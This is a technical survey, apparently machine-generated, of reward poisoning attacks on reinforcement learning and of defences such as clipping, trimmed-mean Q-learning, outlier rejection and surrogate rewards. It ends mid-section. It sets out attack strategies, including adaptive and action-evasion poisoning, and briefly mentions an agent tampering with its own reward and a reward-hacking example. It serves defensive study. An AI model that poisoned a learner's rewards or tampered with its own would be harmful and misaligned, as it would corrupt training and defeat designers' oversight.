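# Defending reinforcement learning against tampered rewards by adjusting the reward signal

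## How tampered rewards mislead a learner, and what a defence can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A simulated robot may get it for walking forward, a recommendation system for clicks, and a language model for answers that a checking program marks as right. The designer picks the reward so that collecting it means doing the intended task. Someone who can alter the numbers during training can therefore change what the agent learns to do, and a standard learning algorithm cannot distinguish an altered reward from a genuine one.

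One family of defences assumes that the attacker can tamper with rewards, and adjusts how the learner uses them. The learner may cap extreme rewards, filter or average rewards, correct them for known error rates, replace them with predictions, or give some of them less weight. How much these adjustments can achieve depends on how rewards shape the learner's behaviour, what the attacker can change, and which of those changes matter, since many do not.

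### How rewards become behaviour

At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and takes an *action*. It then receives a *reward* r and moves to the next state. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task), with each reward weighted γ times as much as the one before it. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, and a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), gives the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s.

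*Q-learning* keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action, and after each step it moves one estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters directly so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

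An attacker who adds δ to the reward shifts the new value estimate by αδ, where α is the learning rate. The error then spreads because each state's estimates are used to update every state that leads to it. In a policy-gradient method, the altered reward changes the return credited to the current action and to earlier actions in the episode. A large enough reduction in that return makes the method lower the probability of an action it would otherwise have raised.

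For example, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 might have to choose between two routes, each two steps long. The left route gives rewards of 0 and then 10, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The right route gives 4 and then 4, for a return of 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, so left is better by 1.4. If an attacker adds 2 to the first reward on the right, that route appears to return 9.6. The agent then learns to go right, and its return under the designer's rewards is 7.6 instead of 9.

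### Who alters the reward

The *observed reward* is the number the learner receives, and the *true reward* is the number the designer intended it to receive. Reward tampering, in the broad sense, is any corruption that makes the two differ. It is usually called *reward poisoning* when an outside party does it during training. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point to systems that take their rewards from users, such as clicks, purchases, time spent on a page or the sentiment of a reply. A hostile user can give such a system a false reward without breaking into it, for example by replying angrily to a polite chatbot. Their closest example to a real case is Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release.

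The agent can also corrupt its own reward, if its actions can affect the program or sensors that produce it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "reward tampering" for this case. Defences that adjust the reward signal mostly assume that the attacker is an outsider. They also assume that the attacker changes only the reward, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list four other targets: the environment and the agent's observations, actions and policy.

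### Changes that leave the best policy alone

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment's dynamics. At the fork, multiplying every reward by 3 gives returns of 27 and 22.8, so left is still better. A negative constant reverses the order, and a factor of −1 gives −9 for left against −7.6.

Adding the same constant to every reward is safe only when the agent cannot change the length of the episode. Adding 5 to each reward at the fork raises both routes' returns by 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, so the gap stays at 1.4. If the agent can also stop at once for a single reward of 8, it should still go left under the true rewards, because that returns 9. But subtracting 5 from every reward changes the return to 3 for stopping and 9 − 9.5 = −0.5 for going left, so the agent learns to stop. A large positive constant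 instead rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious harmless change. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Over an episode these terms cancel in pairs, because the bonus for entering a state is subtracted, with the same discount, when the agent leaves it. After T steps, the terms add up to γᵀ times the potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, and therefore the best policy, stays the same.

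At the fork, let Φ be 2 at the start, 0 on the left route, 10 on the right route and 0 at the end. The first step to the right now gives a reward of 4 + 9 − 2 = 11 and the first step to the left gives −2, so right looks much better at first. The second-step rewards are 4 − 10 = −6 on the right and 10 on the left. The returns are 11 − 5.4 = 5.6 for right and −2 + 9 = 7 for left, each exactly 2 below its true value, so left still ranks higher. This ranking depends on the condition on endings. If the right route finished in a separate end state with a potential of 3, its return would rise by 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 to 8.03, which is higher than the left route's 7.

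Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this result and traced some well-known "bugs" in reward design to bonuses that lack the potential form. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example, a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that received a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles to collect it. No attacker was involved, and circling could not have raised the return if the bonus had been potential-based. Bahrpeyma also gives the converse, that apart from positive scaling and adding constants, no transition-based change except a potential-based bonus is safe in every environment, though others can be safe in particular ones.

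The potential does affect the course of learning. According to a 2003 result by Wiewiora, described by Bahrpeyma, a Q-learning agent that starts with all estimates at zero and receives the shaping term behaves like an unshaped agent whose estimates start at Φ(s), provided both choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. A corruption of this form can slow learning without changing the policy the agent should eventually learn.

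The same limits apply to the defender. If the observed rewards make the wrong policy best, positive rescaling or a potential-based term won't correct that, and adding a constant can help only if episodes vary in length. The defence has to treat some rewards differently from others, so it needs some basis for telling them apart. Doing this can also mislead the agent when there is no attack. For example, capping every reward at 6 would leave the right-hand route at 7.6 but reduce the left-hand route to 5.4, so the agent would go the wrong way at the fork.

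### What attackers can do

No learner can withstand unrestricted corruption, so every defence assumes some limit on the attacker, and the choice of limit largely determines the method.

The mildest assumption is that a reward of 0 or 1 is flipped at random. A true 0 is observed as a 1 with probability p, the false-positive rate, and a true 1 is observed as a 0 with probability q, the false-negative rate. An action that succeeds with probability μ then has an average observed reward of p + (1 − p − q)μ. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, success rates of 60% and 50% appear as 0.52 and 0.45. The flips scale differences in the true reward by J = 1 − p − q, here 0.7, so as long as J is positive and episodes have a fixed length, they weaken the signal but preserve the order. This argument assumes that the error rates depend only on the true reward, a condition called *class-conditional noise*. If instead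 the only errors are false negatives on the better action, at a rate of 40%, its 60% success rate appears as 0.36, below the worse action's 0.50.

In the *contamination model*, the attacker replaces a fixed fraction of the rewards with values it chooses. If those values are unbounded, a small fraction is enough to mislead the learner. For example, replacing one in a hundred of the first rewards on the right route with 200 raises their average from 4 to 5.96 and the route's apparent return to 9.56. Other analyses limit the *corruption level* ζ, the total size of all changes over training, and let the attacker decide how to distribute those changes.

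An attacker with a limited budget may also want the agent to learn a particular behaviour. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent moves along a line of five states, losing 0.1 with each move and earning 1 at the right-hand end. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. The attacker knows the environment, can see the agent's Q-table, and may change each reward by at most Δ. Under the usual conditions on the learning rate, these changes can shift a Q-value by no more than Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. So if the best action's Q-value in every state exceeds the second-best action's by more than twice that amount, the agent ends up with the best policy whatever the attacker does.

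At the fork, this guarantees that the learner is safe if the attacker changes each reward by less than 0.1 × 1.4 / 2 = 0.07. The bound is cautious because it allows for endless episodes. Over two steps, an attacker who raises every reward on the right and lowers every reward on the left needs to change each by about 0.37. Zhang and colleagues also derive a threshold above which some attack is certain to succeed, which is 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 at the fork. They conclude that reward designers can make a task harder to attack by widening the gaps between good and bad actions. The gaps must exist before the attacker acts, because a learner that scales up the rewards it receives also scales up the corruption.

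An *adaptive attacker* changes the corruption in response to the learner or the defence. Zhang and colleagues compare attacks that follow a fixed rule for each transition with attacks that also track the agent's current estimates. Under mild conditions, the adaptive attack forces the target behaviour in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while fixed-rule attacks need exponentially many. The proof assumes that the adaptive attacker can make larger changes and that there are only a few target states.

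*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling a wireless network, describes a cruder adaptive attack. Whenever the agent's recent rewards show that it is doing well, the attacker flips the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. The shrinking does harm because it affects only the rewards that follow good behaviour; shrinking every reward by the same factor would not. Halving the rewards on the left route at the fork, for instance, lowers its return to 4.5, well short of 7.6. Attackers who adapt to the defence are even harder to plan for. If they know that the learner discards every reward above 10, for example, they can send 9.9.

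### A demonstration with deep learning

The fork and the five-state line are small enough to solve by hand. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tests whether poisoning also works on the neural-network agents in common use, using eight simulated control tasks. The attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the dynamics of the environment, and sees only the current state, action and reward. It can corrupt only a limited number of steps, and must also stay within limits on the change per step and the total change within an episode.

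Of the three attacks compared, the *random-time* attack adds a fixed amount to the reward at randomly chosen steps. The other two start by generating a random policy. *Action evasion* penalises the agent whenever its action is close to the one that policy would choose, in the expectation that the task requires some of the forbidden actions. *Action inducing* penalises the agent whenever its action differs from the random policy's. These two attacks require little tampering because the attacker seldom has to impose a penalty once the agent has learned to avoid them.

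The results below are for the learning algorithm TD3 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each score is the true return of the best policy the agent reached at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, the score was 3,502.

| Share of steps corrupted | Random-time attack | Action evasion | Action inducing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
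| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

At 1%, the random-time attack had almost no effect, while action evasion cut the score by more than 95%. The rule about constants explains most of the difference. Corruption that affects every state and action with the same probability and by the same amount adds, on average, a constant to the reward. Xu and colleagues prove that this is harmless when all policies give episodes of equal length.

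An attack on 1% of the steps can still change the rewards a lot. Each change on Hopper was 25 in size, while a very good policy averages about 4 per step, and over 600,000 training steps the corruption level could reach 6,000 × 25 = 150,000. The damage also varied with the learner. With another algorithm, SAC, action evasion left a score of 2,220 at 1% and 55 at 2%. Some attacks failed, for instance on the task LunarLander with one variant of deep Q-learning. Action inducing did less harm on Hopper at 2% than at 1%, which is a reason to treat any single figure with some care.

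Xu and colleagues also tried flipping the sign of the reward. Flipping it at every step makes the worst policy look best. When they flipped it at only 1% of steps, TD3 scored 3,157 on Hopper, and the score on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, fell by about a fifth, roughly as much as it did from corrupting rewards at random times. An earlier proposal for a robust learner used sign flipping as its test, and Xu and colleagues warn that success against such a weak attack gives a false sense of security.

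### Measuring what a defence recovers

Testing a defence takes at least three training runs, all scored with the true reward. The *clean-trained* score comes from the ordinary algorithm on uncorrupted rewards, the *undefended* score from the same algorithm on corrupted rewards, and the *defended* score from the algorithm with the defence switched on, under the same corruption. The recovered share relates them:

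recovered share = (defended − undefended) / (clean-trained − undefended)

In an invented example, an agent scores 3,500 after clean training, 500 under attack, and 2,000 under attack with a defence. The defence recovers 1,500 of the 3,000 points lost, so the recovered share is one half. A share of 1 means the defence undid all the damage, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative share means the agent would have scored higher without it. The result is hard to interpret without all three scores. A defended score of 2,000 could be a large improvement on 500 or a slight decline from 2,100, and without the clean-trained score nobody can tell how much damage remains. A fourth run, with the defence on and no attack, shows whether, and by how much, the defence itself lowers the score.

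The recovered share also becomes meaningless when the attack does little harm. Random-time corruption of 1% of steps lowered the score of Xu and colleagues' TD3-trained Hopper agent by only 20 points. A defence that happened to score 10 points higher would have a recovered share of one half, even though 10 points is far less than the variation between runs. Action evasion at the same 1% lowered the agent's score by 3,343 points.

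## Clipping, filtering and averaging the observed reward

Clipping is the simplest way to adjust a reward. The designer chooses a lowest and a highest permitted value, and the learner replaces any reward outside that range with the nearer limit. If the range runs from 0 to 1, a reward of −10 becomes 0 and a reward of 0.6 is unchanged. Clipping needs no record of earlier rewards and adds negligible computation.

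### What clipping leaves to the attacker

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions whose true rewards average 0.80 and 0.75. An attacker replaces 10% of the first action's rewards with −10. The observed average for that action is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.28, so the agent learns to prefer the second action.

Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 turns each −10 into 0 and raises the average to 0.72. The estimate is then 0.08 below the truth instead of 1.08 below it. But 0.72 is still less than 0.75, so the agent makes the same wrong choice and the recovered share is zero. The attacker could have achieved the same result by writing 0 instead of −10, because clipping doesn't change false rewards that are already in the range.

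Clipping forces the attacker to tamper with more rewards. An attacker who can write −10 needs to control only about 0.5% of the first action's rewards to push its average below 0.75, while one who can go no lower than 0 needs more than 6.25%. Let W be the width of the permitted range, and suppose the attacker replaces a fraction ε of every action's rewards. The most damaging attack writes the lowest permitted value for the better action and the highest for the other. If all true rewards lie within the range, the better action still has the higher average as long as the true gap exceeds εW/(1 − ε). With ε at 10% and W at 1, this threshold is 0.11, about twice the gap in the example, so the attacker could reverse the order there but not for actions worth 0.80 and 0.60.

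A narrower range helps if the designer knows enough to set one. If the first action's true rewards were always between 0.7 and 0.9, clipping to that range would give 0.79 and the agent would choose correctly. A range that is too narrow clips true rewards, as the cap of 6 did at the fork.

### Medians and trimmed means

A few extreme rewards can change an average a lot but barely move the median, the middle value when the rewards are in order. If the first action's true reward is always 0.80, 90% of its observed rewards are 0.80, and so is the median, whatever values the attacker gives the rest. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, point out that Q-learning can use the median this way whenever true rewards are constant and the attacker corrupts less than half of them. Once the agent has visited each state and action often enough,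 it learns as well as it would from clean rewards.

The median can fail even with no attacker present, because actions with different average rewards can have the same median. Suppose each of two actions gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with success rates of 80% and 75%. The median reward is 1 for both, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

A *trimmed mean* is a compromise between the mean and the median. The learner sorts the rewards, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. If 90 of the first action's rewards are close to 0.80 and ten are −10, dropping ten from each end removes all the tampered rewards and gives an average near 0.80. When every reward is a one or a zero, trimming does no better than clipping. Suppose the attacker turns 10% of the first action's rewards into zeros, leaving about 72 ones and 28 zeros in every hundred. Dropping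 ten from each end leaves 62 ones and 18 zeros, an average of 0.775. The second action has 75 ones and 25 zeros, so its trimmed mean is higher, at 65/80, or 0.81.

No other formula applied to these rewards could do better. When 10% of the rewards are false, an observed success rate of 72% is consistent with a true rate of 80% if every false reward is a 0, or 69% if every false reward is a 1. The second action's 75% lies between the two, so the learner would need more information about the task or the attacker to choose correctly.

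### Robust Q-learning

In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) add a trimmed mean to Q-learning. They first show that if an attacker replaces each reward with probability ε, ordinary Q-learning still converges, but to the values of a different task, whose average rewards include the attacker's replacements.

In one example, two actions lead to equally good futures but give immediate rewards of d and −d. If d = 1 and an attacker replaces a fraction ε = 1% of the rewards, writing −999 for the good action and 999 for the bad one, the good action's average reward becomes 0.99 − 9.99 = −9 and the bad action's becomes 9. Both learned values are wrong by 10, and the agent prefers the bad action. Larger false rewards can make the error arbitrarily large for any ε above zero.

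The robust version replaces the latest reward in the Q-learning update with an estimate that it computes from the history of each state and action:

1. It stores all M rewards observed so far for that state and action, and splits them into two halves.
2. It sorts one half and reads off a low and a high cutoff. The share of rewards beyond each cutoff is 8ε + 24 log(4/δ₁)/M, where δ₁ is a very small permitted probability of failure.
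3. In the other half, it moves every reward beyond a cutoff to that cutoff, and then takes the average.
4. If the average is still larger in size than a threshold, it cuts the average back to the threshold.

The threshold guards against rare failures of the trimmed mean, which is accurate only with high probability and after enough observations. Without it, a single extreme estimate could spread through the Q-table. The threshold starts at 2r̄, where r̄ is the known bound on the rewards, and later tightens towards r̄ plus an allowance for corruption.

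The guarantee concerns the largest error anywhere in the Q-table after T iterations. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Maity and Mitra prove that with high probability this error is at most

(initial error)/T + O(r̄ / ((1 − γ)^(5/2) √T)) + O(r̄√ε / (1 − γ))

where O(·) hides a constant factor. The first two terms shrink as training continues and match the known results for Q-learning on clean rewards. The last term remains however long the agent trains. It depends on how many rewards the attacker corrupts but not on the size of the lies, so writing −1,000,000 gains the attacker nothing over a more modest lie.

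This bound is a large improvement on an unlimited error, but it does not ensure that the agent picks the right action. The best action's lead must still be more than twice the error. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 1% corruption, the last term is 1 before multiplying by the hidden constant, while no Q-value can exceed 10. Because of the square root, cutting the corruption to a quarter only halves the term. The proof also requires ε to be below 1/16, because above that the low cutoff would exceed the high one, so it does not cover the 10% corruption in the two-action example.

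The square root is unavoidable if the learner knows only the average and spread of the true rewards. Maity and Mitra (2025) prove this by constructing two tasks that look identical to the learner. In a simple version, each task has one action. In the first task, the true reward is always 0, and the attacker replaces it with 10 in 1% of cases. In the second, the true reward is 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and the attacker leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged. The true averages are 0 and 0.1, and the learner cannot tell which is correct, however much data it collects.

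When the learner knows the range of the true rewards, clipping has a better guarantee than the trimmed mean. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) shows that the error in an average reward is then proportional to ε times the width of the range, instead of √ε times the standard deviation. If 1% of rewards between 0 and 1 are corrupted, the error is 0.01 with clipping and up to 0.05 with the trimmed mean, ignoring constants. The trimmed mean is more useful when true rewards have no firm limit.

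Trimming can also discard true rewards when nobody attacks. With ε set to 1%, each cutoff removes at least the most extreme 8% of rewards, so a true reward that arrives on only 5% of visits disappears from the estimate. The method is also slow to start. For a task with 100 states, 40 actions, a million iterations and a 5% overall chance of failure, the agent must collect about 1,550 rewards for each state and action before the formula puts the low cutoff below the high one.

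### What robust Q-learning must know, and how it performed

The 2024 algorithm takes as inputs the corruption fraction ε, a bound on the rewards (or on their averages and variances) and the allowed probability of failure. It also assumes that a simulator supplies a fresh reward for every state and action at each iteration. The 2025 paper relaxes several of these conditions. It allows ε to be overestimated, but the guarantee weakens as the estimate rises, and an estimate four times too high doubles the corruption term. One variant needs no bound on the rewards, because its threshold starts small and eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

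The 2025 algorithms also work for an agent that observes one state-action pair at a time as it moves through its environment, but the corruption term in their guarantee is larger when the agent visits some pairs rarely. If the rarest pair accounts for 1% of steps, the term is 100 times larger. The 2026 paper avoids this increase by collecting rewards in long batches and updating the whole Q-table once per batch. Its proof assumes that the attacker can corrupt only a random subset of rewards, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker that can target the rarest pairs.

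The 2024 paper is theoretical, so the experimental evidence comes from follow-up work. Maity and Mitra tested the 2025 algorithms on small standard tasks, including FrozenLake, CliffWalking and Taxi. They report that ordinary Q-learning made significant errors, while the robust versions came close to the correct values. They then tested the batch version on a grid with 100 states and 40 actions, where average true rewards were at most 10. The attacker replaced between 0.1% and 1% of rewards with −1,000,000 and, at the same rates, replaced the agent's observation of the next state with a random one. Over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning was badly wrong, while the robust version again settled near the correct values. The robust version also settled near them with 20% corruption, although the proof covers only about 8%.

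These tests were easy for a filter because a reward of −1,000,000 stands out among rewards of around 10. Clipping to a sensible range would have removed nearly all of its effect. The experiments compared the trimmed mean with ordinary Q-learning, so they don't show what it adds to clipping. They also don't show how well it works against false rewards of ordinary size.

The results also measure errors in the Q-table instead of the true return of the learned policy, and the two can differ widely. The attack corrupts rewards at the same rate in every state and action, so it shifts the average reward by a nearly constant amount, about −1,000 at a corruption rate of 0.1%, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The undefended agent's decisions probably still suffered, because rare but huge corrupted rewards make its estimates extremely noisy. The Q-table error can't show how much they suffered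 or what share of the lost return the defense recovered.

### Rejecting outliers in a wireless network

A trimmed mean for each state and action needs many visits to the same state, which an agent with continuous observations never makes. *Outlier rejection* instead compares each new reward with recent rewards from any state. The learner keeps a running mean and standard deviation, and accepts a reward only if it lies within χ standard deviations of the mean. A smaller rejection threshold χ makes the filter stricter.

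*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* combines this filter with clipping. The agent controls a transmitter's beams and a panel that reflects the transmitted signals towards the receivers, and its main reward is the users' total data rate. The learner clips each reward to the range from −2 to 2, then checks it against the mean and standard deviation of recently accepted rewards. If the reward fails the check, the learner discards the whole experience, including the state and action. The default χ is 2. The first ten rewards set the initial mean and standard deviation, and the method assumes that no attack has begun by then.

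The attacks described earlier strike when the agent is doing well. Among them, the filter handles inversion (flipping the reward's sign) much better than scaling. If recent rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a filter with χ = 2 accepts anything from 0.2 to 1.8. Inversion turns a reward of 1 into −1, which clipping leaves unchanged but the filter rejects. Scaling by 0.5 turns the same reward into 0.5, which both methods let through.

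The results without the defence show that this weakness could matter. The study varied the performance level at which the attacker steps in. The agent did better when that level was higher, because the attacker then acted less often. With the level at 1.8, scaling suppressed learning more than inversion did, but the defence was tested only against inversion, with the level at 0.5.

In that test, the undefended agent settled on a poor policy, while the defended agent kept a steadier and higher data rate throughout training. The study averaged its results over ten random seeds but describes the two curves without giving scores, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance the filter recovered. The study also suggests that the filter would cope with spikes, bursts and biased shifts in the reward because it detects statistical deviations instead of particular attacks. That is plausible for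 spikes, but a small or gradual shift could stay within the accepted band and move the running mean.

The study also discusses a stricter setting, χ = 1, and concludes that it removes corrupted rewards without harming normal learning. The evidence comes from agents under attack, but any harm to normal learning would be easiest to see without an attack. If true rewards follow a bell curve, χ = 2 rejects about 5% of them and χ = 1 about 32%. The accepted range can also shrink over time, because the filter recalculates the standard deviation from the rewards it has accepted. Cutting a bell curve at one standard deviation on each side reduces its standard deviation to 54% of the original, so the next range would be narrower still. If an agent suddenly discovers a much better action, the filter may reject the new, higher rewards as outliers.

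Unlike clipping, rejection also removes experience from training. Discarding a false reward keeps the agent from learning that a good action is bad, but the agent doesn't learn that the action was good either. An attacker who tampers with rewards mainly when the agent does well can therefore make the filter discard the most useful experience.

### Averaging over several environments

The learner can also average across separate copies or variants of the task. In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bouhaddi and Adi proposed training an agent in several randomly drawn environments with different dynamics. The agent learns Q-values in each environment, averages them by weighting each environment by its probability, and chooses the action with the highest average.

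They assume that the attacker knows the environments and the learning algorithm but cannot poison every reward in every environment, because doing so would risk detection. The benefit depends heavily on this limit. In the earlier example, the two actions are worth 0.80 and 0.75. Suppose the agent trains in five equally likely environments with these same values. If the attacker poisons rewards in one environment, and the first action's average there is 0.72 after clipping, its average over all five is 0.784 and the agent chooses correctly. With three poisoned environments, the average is 0.752 and the agent still chooses correctly. With four, it falls to 0.736 and the agent chooses wrongly.

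Rewards still need clipping when they are averaged over environments. Without clipping, writing −10 for 10% of the first action's rewards in one environment lowers the average over all five to 0.584, so tampering with a single environment is enough to distort the average. Taking the median across the five instead would remove that environment's effect. The best action also differs between real variants of a task, so a policy based on the average may not be optimal for any of them, even when all the rewards are genuine.

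Bouhaddi and Adi add a test to detect attacks. The learner computes the variance of the observed rewards across environments, divides it by the variance expected without poisoning, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold h. Suppose the expected rewards in five environments are 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. Lowering the middle one by 0.08 makes the variance about six times larger, which the test should catch. If an attacker lowers all five by the same amount, the variance doesn't change, so an attacker who can reach every environment can evade the test. The test also requires the expected unpoisoned reward in each environment, and a learner with reliable values for these could compare them with the observed rewards directly.

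The paper's introduction refers to experimental results, but it contains no experiments, so the gain over an undefended agent is unknown. Sources also disagree about how much computation the method needs. Bouhaddi and Adi call it computationally efficient, while *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* rates the computational overhead of training in several environments as high and that of its own filter as minimal.

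## Undoing known error rates with surrogate rewards

A learner that uses trimmed means or outlier filters has to guess which rewards are false. If it knows how often each kind of error occurs, it can instead keep every reward and correct the average. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a *surrogate reward* whose average over the possible errors equals the true reward.

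The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. In randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, people answer a sensitive question falsely with a known probability. No single answer reveals the truth about anyone, but the analyst can still work out the true proportion. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017) applied this to repeated choices between actions, where the average observed reward is related to the average true reward in a known way. Wang and colleagues adapted their version from a 2013 method for training classifiers on mislabelled examples. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes having to know the error rates as the practical bottleneck of such methods. The same correction is now used to train language models, as in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), and agents that operate a computer, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*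 (2026).

### Two reward levels

Suppose the true reward r is either 0 or 1, with false-positive rate p and false-negative rate q. A true 0 then has an average observed reward of p, and a true 1 has an average of 1 − q, which equals p + J. One formula covers both:

E[observed | r] = p + J × r

Subtracting p and dividing by J gives a reward whose average is r:

surrogate = (observed − p) / J

This works unless J is zero. In that case, true 0s and true 1s produce observed 1s equally often, so the observed reward contains no information about the true reward.

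If p = q = 0.3, then J = 0.4. An observed 1 becomes 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and an observed 0 becomes −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. When the true reward is 1, the surrogate averages 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1. When it is 0, the surrogate averages 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0. The surrogate matches the true reward on average, but its two possible values are 2.5 apart instead of 1. For a given true reward, this raises the variance from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.21/0.4², or about 1.31.

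With two reward levels, the correction only shifts and rescales the observed reward. If J is positive and episodes have a fixed length, this cannot change which policy is best, so an undefended agent with enough data should learn the same policy. The surrogate also doesn't make good actions easier to recognise, because it multiplies both the gap between a true 0 and a true 1 (from 0.4 to 1) and the standard deviation (from 0.46 to 1.15) by 2.5. In a basic policy-gradient method, dividing the rewards by 0.4 has the same effect as making the learning rate 2.5 times larger.

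The shift matters when the agent can affect the length of an episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing a task, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. With p = q = 0.3, the observed reward for each idle step averages 0.3. At a discount factor of 0.9, idling forever appears to return 0.3/0.1 = 3 and finishing at once only 0.7, so the undefended agent learns to idle. With the surrogate reward, the expected return is 0 for idling and 1 for finishing at once.

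Division by J matters when J is negative. If p = q = 0.7, then J = −0.4, and a true 1 is less likely than a true 0 to be observed as 1. The worst policy then earns the highest observed reward on average, and dividing by J restores the correct order. A learner that knew only that most rewards were false could also restore it by flipping every reward.

### More than two levels

With more reward levels, the correction can do more than rescale. The error rates now form a *confusion matrix* C, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that true level i appears as level j. The learner needs one surrogate value for each observed level. For every true level, the surrogates, weighted by the probabilities in that row, must average to the true reward. Written for all rows at once, this condition is R = C × R̂, where R lists the true levels and R̂ the surrogates. The solution is

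R̂ = C⁻¹R

provided that C has an inverse.

In an invented example, rewards can be 0, 5 or 10. A true 0 always appears as a 0, a true 5 appears as a 10 40% of the time, and a true 10 appears as a 0 50% of the time.

| True reward | Appears as 0 | Appears as 5 | Appears as 10 | Average observed | Average surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 5 |
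| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

An undefended agent that must choose between an action worth 5 and one worth 10 will learn to take the worse one, because the worse action's observed rewards average 7 and the better action's average 5. Each row determines one surrogate. The top row sets the surrogate for an observed 0 at 0. The bottom row then requires an observed 10 to count as 20, since half of 20 is 10. In the middle row, 0.6 × R̂ + 0.4 × 20 must equal 5, so an observed 5 counts as −5. The −5 offsets the 20 that the learner receives whenever a true 5 is observed as a 10. With these surrogates, the better action averages 10 and the worse one 5.

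Whether inversion changes the outcome depends on the pattern of errors. If each reward level is observed correctly 90% of the time and the errors are spread evenly over the other levels, the average observed reward is again a constant plus a multiple of the true reward. The surrogate then only rescales the observed reward, however many levels there are.

For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into M intervals and treat each as a reward level with the midpoint as its value. More intervals give a closer approximation but a larger matrix. With 17 intervals, there are 17 × 16 = 272 probabilities to estimate, since each row of the matrix must add up to 1. The learner also can't distinguish between rewards in the same interval. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) later extended the matrix so that corrupted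 rewards can stay continuous.

One matrix can describe only class-conditional noise, so it cannot represent attacks such as action evasion, which penalise particular actions. If the errors differ between states, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate matrix for each state. Their guarantee still holds, but the learner then has to know or estimate every matrix. They also cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and others that no agent can withstand unrestricted corruption.

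### The cost in samples

If the learner knows C, Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the correct values under the usual conditions on the learning rate. To bound the time this takes, Wang and colleagues analyse a variant that learns in T rounds and can request a sample of any state and action. To bring the policy within ε of the best return with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most on the order of

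|S||A|T / (ε²(1 − γ)² det(C)²) × log(|S||A|T / δ)

samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Only the determinant, det(C), depends on the corruption. It is 1 for clean rewards and 0 when C has no inverse.

With two reward levels, the determinant equals J, so the bound grows as 1/J². Relative to clean rewards, it is about 1.6 times higher at p = q = 0.1, 6.25 times higher at 0.3 and 100 times higher at 0.45. The square arises because the number of rewards needed for an equally precise average is proportional to their variance. An action that succeeds half the time has a reward variance of 0.25. At p = q = 0.3, its surrogate has a variance of 0.25/0.16 = 1.56, so the learner needs 6.25 times as many rewards. An undefended learner also needs 6.25 times as many to tell two such actions apart, because the corruption has narrowed the gap between their average rewards.

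The bound can be far too pessimistic when there are many levels. With 17 levels and a 10% error rate spread evenly over the 16 wrong levels, det(C) is about 0.17 and the bound is 36 times higher than for clean rewards, even though the surrogate is just the observed reward, shifted and multiplied by 1.12.

To limit the extra variance, the learner can mix the two signals:

training reward = (1 − η) × observed + η × surrogate

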